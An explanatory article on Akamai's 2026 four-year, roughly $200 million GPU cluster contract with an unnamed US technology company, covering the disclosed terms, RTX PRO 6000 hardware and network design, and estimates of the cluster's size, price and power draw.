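# Akamai's $200 million AI compute contract of 2026

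## What did Akamai announce?

Akamai's 2026 AI compute contract is a four-year agreement in which a large US technology company, which Akamai has not named, will spend at least about $200 million on Akamai's cloud services. The customer will spend most of that money renting a GPU cluster. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that does many calculations in parallel, and AI developers use GPUs both to train models and to run them. A GPU cluster consists of many GPU servers connected by a fast network and shared storage so they can work together. A model too big for one server's memory can run across several, and the operator of a busy chatbot can spread users' questions over hundreds. This cluster has several thousand GPUs, all for the one customer.

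Akamai disclosed the contract on February 19, 2026, during its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025. According to the transcript, *AKAM Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (Akamai, 2026), chief financial officer Ed McGowan described a "minimum 4-year spend of approximately $200 million", with a "large majority" of it for Akamai Inference Cloud, the company's GPU-based service for running AI models. In a press release on March 5, 2026, Akamai (2026) said the cluster would use NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition (RTX PRO 6000) GPUs in a data center with high-density power. The customer will also use other cloud services on Akamai's wider network.

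Akamai's contract of September 24, 2026, with the AI developer Anthropic is separate from the $200 million contract and far larger. It is worth $11.6 billion, according to Riley (2026) in *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal*. It covers work on ordinary processors (CPUs) over seven years, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*.

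### The terms

The $200 million is a minimum. McGowan told analysts in February that he expected the revenue to be fairly even over the term, with perhaps some upside as the customer's usage grows, so $50 million a year is a reasonable average to assume. None of it was due before the fourth quarter of 2026, because Akamai first had to order the GPUs, find space for them and install them, and the customer then had to run its own tests before a full launch.

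Akamai has not said when the four years begin. If they begin on the first day of service, the $200 million minimum averages $50 million a year. If they begin at signing, which happened no later than February 2026, the minimum is spread over roughly three years and five months of service, and the average rises to about $59 million a year.

McGowan called it Akamai's largest compute contract so far. It was twice the size of a $100 million compute contract from the year before. The next largest new contract whose value Akamai gave on the call was a five-year, $47 million commitment from a hardware maker. The $200 million contract remained the largest until May 7, when Akamai announced a $1.8 billion contract with another customer (*AKAM Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The February contract also brought in new revenue. The customer already bought other Akamai services, but the two sides signed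 outside the normal renewal cycle, and McGowan said Akamai had not given up any delivery revenue to win the contract.

The discussion of depreciation in Akamai's *Annual Report 2025* probably refers to the same agreement when it lists support for "a new enterprise cloud computing customer" among the company's planned investments. The timing fits, and the customer was new to Akamai's cloud business, although it already used other Akamai services. The passage doesn't include a name, amount or date.

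### The company

Akamai has operated since 1998 and became known for its content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers in many places that keep copies of web content close to the people who request it. When someone in Madrid plays a video whose owner is in California, a server in or near Madrid can supply the copy, which shortens the wait and reduces the load on the owner's servers. At the end of 2025, the network had more than 4,300 locations in about 700 cities and over 130 countries.

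Akamai's security business grew out of the same position. Traffic to a customer's website passes through Akamai's servers first, so Akamai can filter out an attack near its source, before the separate streams of traffic combine and overwhelm the site. Security is now by far the larger business.

Akamai added cloud computing later, when it bought Linode in 2022. Linode rented virtual servers (shares of a physical machine that behave like separate computers), mostly to individual developers. Its products became the base of the category Akamai reports as Cloud Infrastructure Services (CIS). CIS covers rented computing and storage, a product for running small programs on Akamai's distributed servers, and partners' software on the same platform. The $200 million contract falls under CIS.

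Akamai (2026) reported revenue of $4.208 billion for 2025. Its annual report also gives the figures for the two previous years, which explain much of the company's interest in a contract like this one.

| Revenue, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1,765 | 2,043 | 2,243 |
| Delivery | 1,542 | 1,318 | 1,257 |
| Cloud computing | 504 | 630 | 708 |
| *of which CIS* | *174* | *230* | *314* |
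| Total | 3,812 | 3,991 | 4,208 |

Revenue from delivery, Akamai's original business, fell 19 percent in two years, mainly because customers negotiated lower prices at renewal and one large social media company moved traffic to its own systems. CIS revenue grew 80 percent over the same period, from a small base.

The contract's $50 million a year equals 1.2 percent of Akamai's 2025 revenue, but 16 percent of CIS revenue that year and about three-fifths of the $84 million by which CIS grew. In February, Akamai forecast that CIS would grow 45 to 50 percent in 2026, which implies revenue of roughly $455 million to $471 million. A full year of the contract would be about 11 percent of that.

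### What the customer is renting

Akamai announced Akamai Inference Cloud in October 2025. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, images or actions, such as a chatbot's reply or a live translation of speech during a call. On the February call, chief executive Tom Leighton gave other examples, including customer support bots, video generation and virtual fitting rooms for clothes.

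The service covers more than its name suggests. Leighton said customers also had post-training in mind, and in March Akamai described its new GPUs as a platform for research, fine-tuning and post-training as well as inference. Post-training is further training that adapts a model after its main training run. For example, a bank might train a general language model on several thousand well-handled customer complaints so that it answers in the form the bank wants. The distinction matters for a cluster of this size because inference for the public often benefits from being close to users, while post-training can run almost anywhere with enough power and a good internal network. Akamai has not said how the customer will divide the cluster between the two.

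Akamai probably does not own the building. The company relies on colocation, which means renting space, power and cooling for its servers in another company's data center. On the February call, McGowan said that Akamai was still using third-party colocation providers and that this might change once it was much larger. He also called the colocation market tight and said the search for space was one reason large contracts take longer to start.

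### Two ways of selling GPU capacity

Until 2026, customers of Akamai's cloud paid according to how much computing they used. Under what Leighton called the traditional model, a customer buys access to a GPU by the hour or pays by the token, the fragment of text (often a short word or part of one) in which language models read and write. A start-up can rent one GPU for an afternoon to test an idea, with no further commitment. In February, Akamai was about to open its GPU service to all customers on these terms, and trial customers had already taken nearly all the GPUs it had placed in some 20 cities.

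Akamai's new model for 2026 is to sell whole clusters, with a customer reserving hundreds or thousands of GPUs in certain locations under a long-term contract. The $200 million agreement is the first large one that Akamai has described in detail. An hourly service can run on a modest number of GPUs in each city, but a cluster needs them together. Leighton therefore expected the number of GPU locations to stay near 20 through 2026 while the locations became much bigger.

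Whether a reservation saves the customer money depends mostly on how many hours the GPUs will be in use. GPUs are usually priced by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Suppose a provider charges $3 per GPU-hour on demand and $2 per GPU-hour for a reservation that the customer pays for around the clock. A reserved GPU then costs $48 a day however much it is used, while an on-demand GPU costs $24 for eight hours of use and $72 for a full day. The two cost the same at 16 hours a day. In general, the reservation is cheaper when the share of hours in use exceeds the reserved price divided by the on-demand price. McGowan said Akamai gives discounts for larger and longer commitments, but he did not say how large the discounts are.

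Long contracts appeal to customers for their guaranteed supply as well as their price. GPUs were scarce in early 2026, and a customer that rents by the hour may find none available when it needs them. McGowan reported that early interest leaned toward buyers who wanted guaranteed capacity of several hundred GPUs or more for several years. He also preferred that kind of business, because Akamai had no record yet of how heavily customers would use GPUs by the hour, and under hourly rental the provider bears the cost of idle machines.

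This kind of reservation moves much of that risk to the customer because it is a committed contract, in which the customer promises to spend a minimum amount over a fixed term. A retailer that commits to $100,000 a month still owes $100,000 if it uses only $80,000 worth of service, and pays for the excess if it uses $130,000 worth. Most of Akamai's revenue already works roughly this way, with monthly commitments that expire if unused. At the end of 2025, the company had $5.2 billion of such revenue under contract but not yet earned, excluding customers who pay only for what they use. The $200 million equals just under 4 percent of that total. Akamai said only that it had signed the contract "recently", so the total may already include it.

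A minimum commitment also may not hold if the provider fails to perform. Most of Akamai's customer agreements include service-level commitments, and Akamai warns in its annual report that breaching them can lead to credits, or to termination and refunds of prepaid amounts. The contract for this single-customer cluster probably includes similar clauses, but Akamai has not published them.

### What Akamai has disclosed

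McGowan said in February that Akamai was not at liberty to name the customer. The company did not give the number of GPUs, the location, the price or the terms for ending the contract early, either then or in the March release. Akamai described the cluster as "multi-thousand", which could mean 2,000 GPUs or 9,000, and the price per GPU would be more than four times as high at 2,000 as at 9,000.

| Item | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
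|---|---|---|
| Value | Minimum of about $200 million, a "large majority" for Akamai Inference Cloud | Exact sum; the cluster's share of it |
| Timing | Four years; revenue expected from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Date of signature; first day of the term |
| Customer | Major US technology company, already an Akamai customer | Name |
| GPUs | Several thousand RTX PRO 6000 | Number |
| Site | A data center with high-density power | Location and operator |
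| Price | None | Price per GPU-hour; size of any discount |
| Early exit | None | Termination rights, penalties and service guarantees |

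## What is in the cluster, and how do the parts work together?

In its March 5 release, Akamai described three main parts of the cluster: the RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, an Ethernet network that connects the servers, and a shared storage system for files. It gave a product name only for the GPU, so exact figures are available only for that part. It described the network and storage by properties such as "non-blocking" and "lossless", without giving their makers or speeds.

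### The GPU

Blackwell is a generation of NVIDIA chips with widely differing products, and the RTX PRO 6000 comes from its graphics line. Besides tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models, it has circuits for tracing light through a 3D scene and for encoding video. NVIDIA also makes workstation versions, but the Server Edition in Akamai's cluster has no fan and relies on the server's airflow for cooling.

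Each of these GPUs has 96 gigabytes (GB) of GDDR7, a fast type of memory common on graphics cards, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. The processor can read that memory at 1,597 GB per second, a rate known as the memory bandwidth. The workstation card's memory is a little faster, at 1,792 GB per second, and articles sometimes give that figure for both cards. The Server Edition draws up to 600 watts, and operators can lower that limit to 400.

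Servers for this GPU commonly hold up to eight. *96GB and 600 Watts* (2026), a blog post about the card, describes an eight-GPU server from HPE, and Akamai's general GPU service also offers up to eight per machine. Eight GPUs at full power draw 4.8 kilowatts, not counting the server's other parts. Four such servers in one rack would need more than 19 kilowatts for the GPUs alone, which helps explain why Akamai mentioned high-density power.

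A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training, and the number format sets how many bits each one uses. The tensor cores work with 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16), 8-bit formats (FP8 and INT8), 6-bit FP6 and 4-bit FP4, as well as TF32, a more precise format used mainly in training. Using fewer bits saves memory and time but makes each number less exact. NVIDIA says careful conversion to FP4 loses virtually no quality, and Akamai puts the accuracy loss below 1 percent. Both companies make money from this GPU, and the loss varies with the model and the task, so a customer would need to test its own models.

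The GPU plugs into the server through PCI Express 5.0 (PCIe), the standard slot for expansion cards, which carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. It has no NVLink, NVIDIA's much faster direct connection between GPUs, so two RTX PRO 6000s in one server have to exchange data over PCIe.

NVIDIA builds its Blackwell GPUs for large-scale training differently. The B200 usually comes eight to a server, and the GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs. The table gives figures per GPU. Most of the B200 figures come from Lenovo Press, and the GB200 NVL72 figures are NVIDIA's rack totals divided by 72. NVIDIA's figures for an eight-GPU server imply 8 terabytes (TB) per second of memory bandwidth per B200, slightly above Lenovo's 7.7.

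| Per GPU | RTX PRO 6000 | B200 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB GDDR7 | 180 GB HBM3e | 186 GB HBM3e |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 7.7 to 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Direct GPU-to-GPU link | None | NVLink, in groups of 8 | NVLink, in groups of 72 |
| Speed between GPUs, both directions added | 0.13 TB/s (PCIe) | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic, thousand trillion operations per second | 4 | 18 | 20 |

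The arithmetic figures are best cases that assume the chip can skip many zeros in the model. HBM3e is memory stacked next to the processor, with a much wider connection than GDDR7. A B200 has about five times the memory bandwidth of an RTX PRO 6000, and its connection to other GPUs is about 14 times as fast. At full power, it draws 1,000 watts and has nearly three times as much memory bandwidth per watt as the RTX PRO 6000.

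### How large a model fits in one GPU's memory?

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so 96 GB holds 48 billion parameters.

The weights can't fill all the memory, though, because a model answering a user also has to store intermediate results for the text so far. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. The third column below leaves a fifth of the memory free, which is only a rule of thumb.

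| Bits per parameter | Largest model, weights only | With a fifth of memory free | Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 billion | 38 billion | 140 GB (two GPUs) |
| 8 | 96 billion | 77 billion | 70 GB (one GPU) |
| 4 | 192 billion | 154 billion | 35 GB (one GPU) |

The 4-bit row's maximum of 192 billion parameters is slightly too high for NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of the format. NVFP4 adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, so each parameter takes up 4.5 bits and the maximum falls to about 171 billion. One RTX PRO 6000 can still hold a fairly large model, but a model with 480 billion parameters needs about 240 GB at 4 bits and has to be split over several GPUs, which then exchange data for every token.

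### How fast can one GPU answer?

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the weights from memory. With a single request, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. That gives a simple upper limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A 49-billion-parameter model at 8 bits has 49 GB of weights, so a GPU with 1,597 GB/s of memory bandwidth can generate at most about 33 tokens per second for one request. Akamai tested a model of this size on one of its GPUs in Los Angeles in October 2025 and measured 27 tokens per second for one request, or 84 percent of the limit. On a B200, the limit would be about 157 tokens per second.

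At 4 bits, the limit for the same model rises to roughly 60, but Akamai measured only 30 and didn't explain why. Many 4-bit models keep some layers at higher precision, and the software adds delays, so the formula is more useful for ruling out speeds than for predicting them.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-Coder-480B, for example, has 480 billion parameters but uses about 35 billion per token. It takes up as much memory as other models of its size, but the GPUs read far fewer of its weights for each token of a single reply.

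Batching, or processing several requests together, raises total output. If 100 people are each waiting for their next token, the GPU can read a block of weights once and use it for all 100. Akamai's 8-bit test shows the effect on one GPU.

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each request | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 | 0.04 seconds |
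| 100 | 2,256 | 23 | 0.10 seconds |
| 200 | 3,606 | 18 | 0.14 seconds |

Handling 100 requests at once instead of one raised total output 82-fold and slowed each user's text by only 18 percent. At 23 tokens per second, the text still appears faster than most people read.

The gain from handling more requests at once runs out when the arithmetic circuits are fully busy or the users' caches fill the memory. In Akamai's 4-bit test, doubling the load from 100 requests to 200 added only 27 percent to the output, and the wait for the first token rose from 0.09 seconds to 3.7. The test used short exchanges, with 200 tokens in and 200 out. Questions about long documents would fill the memory much sooner. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) describes a similar trade-off on the B200, where larger batches slowed individual replies and total output was most efficient at around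 32 requests.

Akamai also concluded from its test that the RTX PRO 6000 delivers up to 1.63 times the output of the H100, NVIDIA's previous generation of data center GPU. The comparison is weak because Akamai ran the RTX PRO 6000 at 4 bits in its own data center and the H100 at 8 bits in an NVIDIA test environment. When Akamai ran both GPUs in the NVIDIA environment at 8 bits, the H100 produced 1,863 tokens per second at 100 requests and the RTX PRO 6000 produced 1,040. At 4 bits, the RTX PRO 6000 reached 1,849 there, about the same as the H100 at 8 bits. Akamai did not explain why the RTX PRO 6000 was twice as fast in its Los Angeles data center.

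### The network

The properties Akamai advertised matter most for jobs spread over hundreds of servers, because those jobs depend on the network constantly. A model that fits in one server uses the network for little more than receiving users' questions and sending replies.

A non-blocking network has enough capacity for every server to send at full speed at the same time. Large GPU networks typically have two layers of switches, according to the storage industry association SNIA (2026). Servers connect to "leaf" switches, which connect to one another through "spine" switches. If 32 servers share a leaf switch and each can send 400 gigabits per second, the links from the leaf to the spine must carry 12,800 gigabits per second for the network to be non-blocking. An operator could save money by installing half as many links, but each server would then get only 200 gigabits per second whenever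 all 32 sent data to other parts of the cluster. Engineers call this 2:1 oversubscription. Introl's *NVMe-oF Implementation* describes it as a design for connecting storage servers in very large clusters.

A network with enough total capacity can still become congested. Too much traffic may take one path while another goes unused, or 20 servers may send to the same receiver at once. The switch holds the waiting packets (the small pieces a network divides data into) in a buffer. On ordinary Ethernet, the switch drops packets when the buffer is full and the sender transmits them again, which works well enough for email.

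A lossless network is set up to avoid dropping packets when a switch's buffer is full. As the buffer fills, the switch signals the senders to slow down or pause, and they resume once there is room. A faulty cable or failed switch can still cause packet loss, so "lossless" refers only to how the network handles congestion.

GPU clusters need this more than most systems because they commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA). With RDMA, a network card writes data straight into another machine's memory without the main processor handling each packet. This is very fast, but on many RDMA networks, if one packet is lost, the sender has to resend it and everything after it.

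In training, one such delay can hold up the whole job:

1. Each GPU works through its own share of the training examples and calculates how the model's weights should change.
2. The GPUs exchange these changes and average them, an operation called all-reduce.
3. Every GPU applies the same average, and the next step begins.

No GPU can finish the second stage until the last piece of data arrives. *Infrastructure Is the New Accelerator*, an article from the storage vendor Everpure, says that the slowest packet sets the pace for the entire cluster. If one transfer on a 1,000-GPU job is 50 milliseconds late, all 1,000 GPUs lose up to 50 milliseconds. Rare delays also become common at this scale. If each GPU has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a late transfer in any step, about 63 percent of steps will include at least one.

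A lost packet usually does much less damage during inference. When each server runs its own copy of a model, the loss delays one user's answer and doesn't affect the other servers.

### The storage

GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and 96 GB is far too little to hold a large training dataset. The cluster therefore needs persistent storage that all the servers can reach. Akamai describes this storage as a parallel file storage platform with "NVMe-over-Fabric".

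A parallel file system divides each file into pieces and spreads them over many storage servers. A GPU server can then read from dozens of machines at once, and no single machine has to supply all the GPU servers. NVMe is the standard way for a computer to communicate with fast flash drives inside its case. NVMe-over-Fabric sends the same commands over a network, so a server can use a drive in another rack almost as if the drive were inside the server.

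In rough outline, a GPU server starting a new copy of a chatbot would look up where the pieces of the model file are stored and request many of them at once. The pieces would travel over the network into the server and then over PCIe into GPU memory. The weights stay there, so the model can answer questions for days with little further use of storage. Fine-tuning uses storage more steadily, because the servers keep reading new examples and regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which they can restart after a failure.

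Storage speed matters most when many servers need data at the same time. If 500 servers each load a 70 GB model, the storage must deliver 35,000 GB. That takes almost six minutes at 100 GB per second and 35 seconds at 1,000 GB per second. Akamai advertises "linear scalability", which means that ten times as many storage servers should give about ten times the speed. This also requires a network fast enough to carry the data, since a congested link will slow even the fastest drives. SNIA notes that operators typically keep storage off the network that joins the GPUs. Akamai has not said whether it does so here.

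Supermicro's *Unlocking Petascale Storage I/O in Multi-Tenant AI Environments* (2026) describes a system of this type, with flash drives, a parallel file system from IBM and an Ethernet network from NVIDIA. Akamai may use something similar or quite different. It made an agreement with the storage company VAST Data in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Akamai Technologies partners with Vast Data to speed up AI inferencing*, but the March release doesn't mention VAST.

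### Which workloads suit it?

The cluster suits work that the customer can divide into many separate jobs, each small enough for one GPU, because such jobs hardly need the NVLink connections it lacks. The clearest example is inference with small and medium models, which gain little from being split across GPUs, even on hardware with fast links. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports that splitting an 8-billion-parameter model over eight GPUs raised its output by only 12 to 30 percent, and recommends running separate copies when total output matters most.

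The lower memory bandwidth still does. In *Blackwell Dominates*, Trifonova (2026) compared eight-GPU servers for CloudRift, a GPU rental company. Each request had 8,000 input and 8,000 output tokens, many more than in Akamai's test. The totals below count both.

| Model | GPUs per copy | 8 RTX PRO 6000s, tokens per second | 8 H100s | 8 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 4-bit | 1 | 2,291 | 2,556 | 9,675 |
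| Qwen3-Coder-480B, 4-bit | 4 | 1,603 | 2,329 | 6,438 |
| GLM-4.6, 8-bit | 8 | 1,652 | 2,834 | 8,037 |

The B200s were four to five times as fast on all three models, including the one that fits on a single GPU, so most of that gap must come from the GPUs themselves, probably from their memory bandwidth. The H100 column is a better guide to the effect of splitting a model. The H100s, which do have NVLink, were 12 percent ahead when each GPU ran its own copy and 72 percent ahead when all eight shared one.

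B200s also cost more, but on Trifonova's estimates of what each GPU costs to own and run, the RTX PRO 6000 was about 40 to 70 percent more expensive per token than the B200. It was cheaper than the H100 on all three models. A customer with long conversations to process might do better with B200s if it can get them. The result could differ for short requests, and few independent tests of the RTX PRO 6000 exist. In November 2026, *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B — B200 vs RTX PRO 6000*, a comparison page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had speeds for the B200 but none for the RTX PRO 6000 at the same settings.

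Image and video generation suits the card better. An image model typically refines the whole picture in a series of steps, and each step does a lot of arithmetic for every weight the GPU reads, so memory bandwidth limits it less. NVIDIA reports that the workstation version made an image with the FLUX.dev model in just over 7 seconds at 16 bits and in 3.3 seconds at 4 bits. The Server Edition should come close, as it has the same number of cores. The card also suits 3D rendering, because it has 188 ray-tracing cores and the B200 has none. A film studio could give each GPU a different frame, so the GPUs would barely need to communicate.

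The memory needed for fine-tuning depends on the method. Training all of a model's weights takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the GPU must also store the changes to the weights and some running averages. At that rate, one RTX PRO 6000 has room for only about 6 billion parameters. Another method needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits takes up about 40 GB, so one GPU can often fine-tune it this way. NVIDIA lists fine-tuning among the Server Edition's uses, alongside inference, rendering and scientific computing, but doesn't list training large models from scratch.

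The slow connection between GPUs limits that kind of training most. Suppose eight GPUs in one server train an 8-billion-parameter model and exchange 16 GB of changes after each step. With the usual method, each GPU sends 28 GB, which takes at least 0.44 seconds over PCIe and 0.03 seconds over NVLink. Software can hide some of the delay by sending data while the GPUs are still calculating, but the largest models must also be split across many GPUs, which then exchange results within each step as well. The cluster could train a modest model from scratch, but the same number of B200s would be far better for training one of the largest.

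Running the largest models is possible but awkward, because operators often spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over dozens of GPUs, and every token then has to travel between them. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* attributes that rack's lead in this kind of work to the direct links among its 72 GPUs. One user's test report, *Real-World Performance on 4x RTX PRO 6000 (SM120)*, gives 1.4 to 2.6 tokens per second with the experts spread over PCIe, compared with about 41 in one setup that split every layer over four GPUs. Software faults disrupted several of that user's other runs, so some of the difference may not be due to the hardware.

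### Is it one of the world's largest?

Akamai calls the cluster "one of the world's largest" built from RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition GPUs. This is plausible, since Supermicro's product page *SuperServer SRS-48UAC-RTXPRO* offers ready-made clusters of 32 to 256 of the same GPUs. Even a cluster of 2,000 would equal almost eight of the largest. StorageReview's *NVIDIA RTX PRO Servers Gain Broad Enterprise Adoption* names Disney, Hyundai and TSMC among the early users of servers with this GPU, but doesn't say how many they have. Akamai published no ranking with its claim, and a cloud company or a manufacturer could own a bigger cluster without announcing it.

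The claim is also limited to one model of GPU, and developers of the largest AI models mostly use others. NVIDIA is working on a site in Japan with 27,500 of its newer Rubin GPUs, and its performance projections for the B200 and GB200 assume clusters of 32,768 GPUs. GPU counts also overstate the relative size of Akamai's cluster, because each of its GPUs is less powerful than these. About 14 GB200 racks, containing some 1,000 GPUs, would provide the same total memory bandwidth and peak 4-bit arithmetic throughput as 5,000 RTX PRO 6000s.

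## How many GPUs does $200 million rent, and at what price?

Akamai has said only that the cluster is "multi-thousand", and it has published no price per GPU, so outsiders can only estimate both. The evidence fits roughly 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs at about $1.15 to $2.30 per GPU-hour. About 3,000 GPUs seems most likely, but that estimate depends on several assumptions.

### The formula

A customer that rents a cluster around the clock buys a number of GPU-hours equal to the number of GPUs times the hours in the term. The average price is therefore:

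price per GPU-hour = contract value spent on GPUs ÷ (number of GPUs × hours in the term)

Four years contain about 35,040 hours. Over that time, 2,000 GPUs provide 70.08 million GPU-hours, and $200 million divided by 70.08 million is $2.85.

Only a "large majority" of the $200 million is for Akamai Inference Cloud, though. The last column below is based on an assumed share of 80 percent, or $160 million, but the true share could as easily be 70 or 95 percent.

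| Number of GPUs | Price per GPU-hour if all $200 million goes on GPUs | If 80 percent does |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $2.85 | $2.28 |
| 3,000 | $1.90 | $1.52 |
| 4,000 | $1.43 | $1.14 |
| 5,000 | $1.14 | $0.91 |
| 9,000 | $0.63 | $0.51 |

These prices cover more than the GPUs, because the customer also gets the servers around them, the fast network and probably the shared storage.

The table assumes four full years of service. If the term began at signing, leaving about three years and five months of service, every price in the table rises by about 17 percent. With 3,000 GPUs and the 80 percent share, the price rises from $1.52 to $1.78.

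### Akamai's list price

Akamai's price list from mid-2026 shows $2.50 an hour for one RTX PRO 6000, $5.00 for two and $10.00 for four, and VPSBenchmarks' *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell x1 GPU Plan by Linode* gives the same price for one. Each GPU comes with 16 virtual processor cores, 176 GB of ordinary memory and about 1 TB of storage. When McGowan gave the hourly list price on the February call, he almost certainly said "two-fifty" and meant $2.50, but one transcript prints it as "$250 million", and another has "250" in its raw text and "$250" in its cleaned-up version.

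For a while, customers who kept a GPU all month seem to have paid less. CostBench's *Akamai Pricing 2026* (2026) lists a monthly price of $1,665, or $2.28 an hour, although CostBench marks its figures as unverified. Akamai ended monthly caps for GPUs on July 1, according to its *New billing model for G8 Linodes, GPU Linodes, and additional IPv4* (2026), so a full month at $2.50 an hour now costs about $1,825. Akamai also raised its rates for this GPU in Europe, Singapore and Jakarta that day.

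The list price sets a rough minimum for the size of the cluster. At $2.50 an hour, $160 million (the 80 percent share) rents 1,826 GPUs for four years, and the full $200 million rents 2,283. A customer making Akamai's largest compute commitment to date is unlikely to have agreed to pay more than the public price, so the cluster probably has at least 1,800 GPUs. If $160 million rents exactly 2,000 GPUs, the customer pays $2.28 an hour for each, the same rate as someone renting a single GPU by the month in early 2026. Akamai discounts large, long contracts, so the cluster probably has more than 2,000 GPUs.

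### What other companies charge

Akamai's list price is already fairly low. The median on-demand price among nine other providers was $3.03, according to *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)* (Peterson, 2026). Peterson made the comparison for Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs itself.

| Provider | Lowest listed price per GPU-hour, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vast.ai (median of 10 hosts) | $1.72 |
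| Nebius | $1.80 |
| Runpod | $2.49 |
| CoreWeave | $2.50 |
| *Akamai, list price in mid-2026* | *$2.50* |
| Modal | $3.03 |
| Amazon | $3.36 |
| Google | $4.50 |
| Oracle | $4.50 |
| Microsoft | $5.50 |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle charge the most. The first three are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Amazon's $3.36 price is for a server with one GPU, and its eight-GPU server costs $4.14 per GPU-hour. Nebius and CoreWeave, which are neoclouds (newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs), charge prices closer to Akamai's.

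Akamai agreed on its price by February, nine months before this comparison, but rents don't seem to have changed much in the second half of the year. Peterson's average rose only from $3.19 in early August to $3.27 in early November. However, the Swiss provider cloudscale.ch (2026) announced a price increase in July after customers had at times booked all its servers with the Max-Q version of this GPU, a lower-power workstation model.

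Prices for reserved GPUs would be a better comparison, but few providers publish them. Edgevana's *RTX Pro 6000 GPU Server* lists the workstation version from $1.20 an hour. Its product code includes "RSV", which probably stands for "reserved". At $1.20, $160 million would rent about 3,800 GPUs. If the cluster had 5,000, the price would be $0.91, about a quarter below Edgevana's and roughly half of the cheapest on-demand price in the table. It seems unlikely that Akamai would charge so little for newly bought servers on a specially built network.

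### Why a long commitment earns a discount

A long commitment spares Akamai the cost of idle GPUs. If hourly customers rent a $2.50 GPU 65 percent of the time, it brings in an average of $1.63 an hour over the year. A customer that pays $1.63 an hour around the clock provides the same revenue, more predictably. At 90 percent use, the equivalent price rises to $2.25, so a provider whose GPUs are nearly always busy has less reason to offer a large discount.

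One big contract also takes less work to sell and support than hundreds of small accounts. On Akamai's May call, Leighton said hourly rental brings higher prices but can also bring higher expenses.

The customer takes on the risk that rents will fall. Newer GPUs may make this one look slow in 2029, but the customer will still owe the agreed minimum. In exchange, the customer gets protection against rising prices. When DigitalOcean changed its GPU prices in August 2026, customers with fixed-rate contracts kept their rates until renewal.

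The size of the discount is unclear from McGowan's comments in May. He said customers who reserve capacity can get "slightly better pricing", which suggests a small discount. But he also said that very large contracts may bring operating margins below 30 percent, while GPU rental tends to earn much more than the company average. That difference suggests a larger discount.

A discount of 20 to 50 percent from the list price would put the contract at $2.00 to $1.25 per GPU-hour. At those prices, $160 million for GPUs would rent a cluster of about 2,300 to 3,650 of them.

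### A check from the cost of the equipment

Revenue from the contract also has to cover the hardware, which limits how many GPUs Akamai could afford to supply. Peterson gives the card's retail price as $8,565 at launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in November 2026, and attributes most of the increase to a memory shortage. Akamai ordered its GPUs between those dates and may have received a bulk discount. The other costs below are assumptions for an eight-GPU server.

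| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs | $68,520 | $80,000 | $128,000 |
| Rest of the server and its share of the network and storage | $50,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Total per GPU | about $15,000 | $20,000 | $28,500 |

A remark by McGowan supports the middle figure. In February, an analyst asked him whether a dollar of capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as servers) still brought in about a dollar of revenue. He replied that renting GPUs by the hour at the list price would bring in "a little bit" more. A GPU rented at $2.50 an hour for a full year earns $21,900, so if he meant annual revenue at nearly full use, the equipment would cost around $20,000 per GPU.

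At that cost, a cluster of 8,000 GPUs would use up the $160 million before Akamai had paid for space, electricity or staff. With 5,000 GPUs, the customer would pay $32,000 per GPU over the four years. After the equipment, that leaves $12,000, or $3,000 a year, for all other costs and any profit. The return would be thin, though Akamai might accept it if it expected to rent the GPUs out again afterwards. With 3,000 GPUs, about $33,000 per GPU would remain after the equipment over the same four years.

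The cost of the equipment is also some evidence against the smallest clusters. McGowan said the customer was taking "a good chunk" of the GPUs that Akamai planned to buy for about $250 million. At $20,000 each, 2,000 GPUs would be 16 percent of that sum, 3,000 would be 24 percent and 4,000 would be 32 percent. "A good chunk" could describe any of these shares, but it fits the larger ones better.

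### A check from electric power

Each GPU draws up to 600 watts. The estimate below adds 300 watts per GPU for the rest of the server, the network and the storage, and then 30 percent for cooling and electrical losses. Both additions are assumptions. They bring the total to 1,170 watts per GPU, or:

total power = number of GPUs × (600 + 300) watts × 1.3

| Number of GPUs | GPUs alone, megawatts | All computing equipment | With cooling and losses |
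|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 4,000 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 5,000 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 9,000 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 10.5 |

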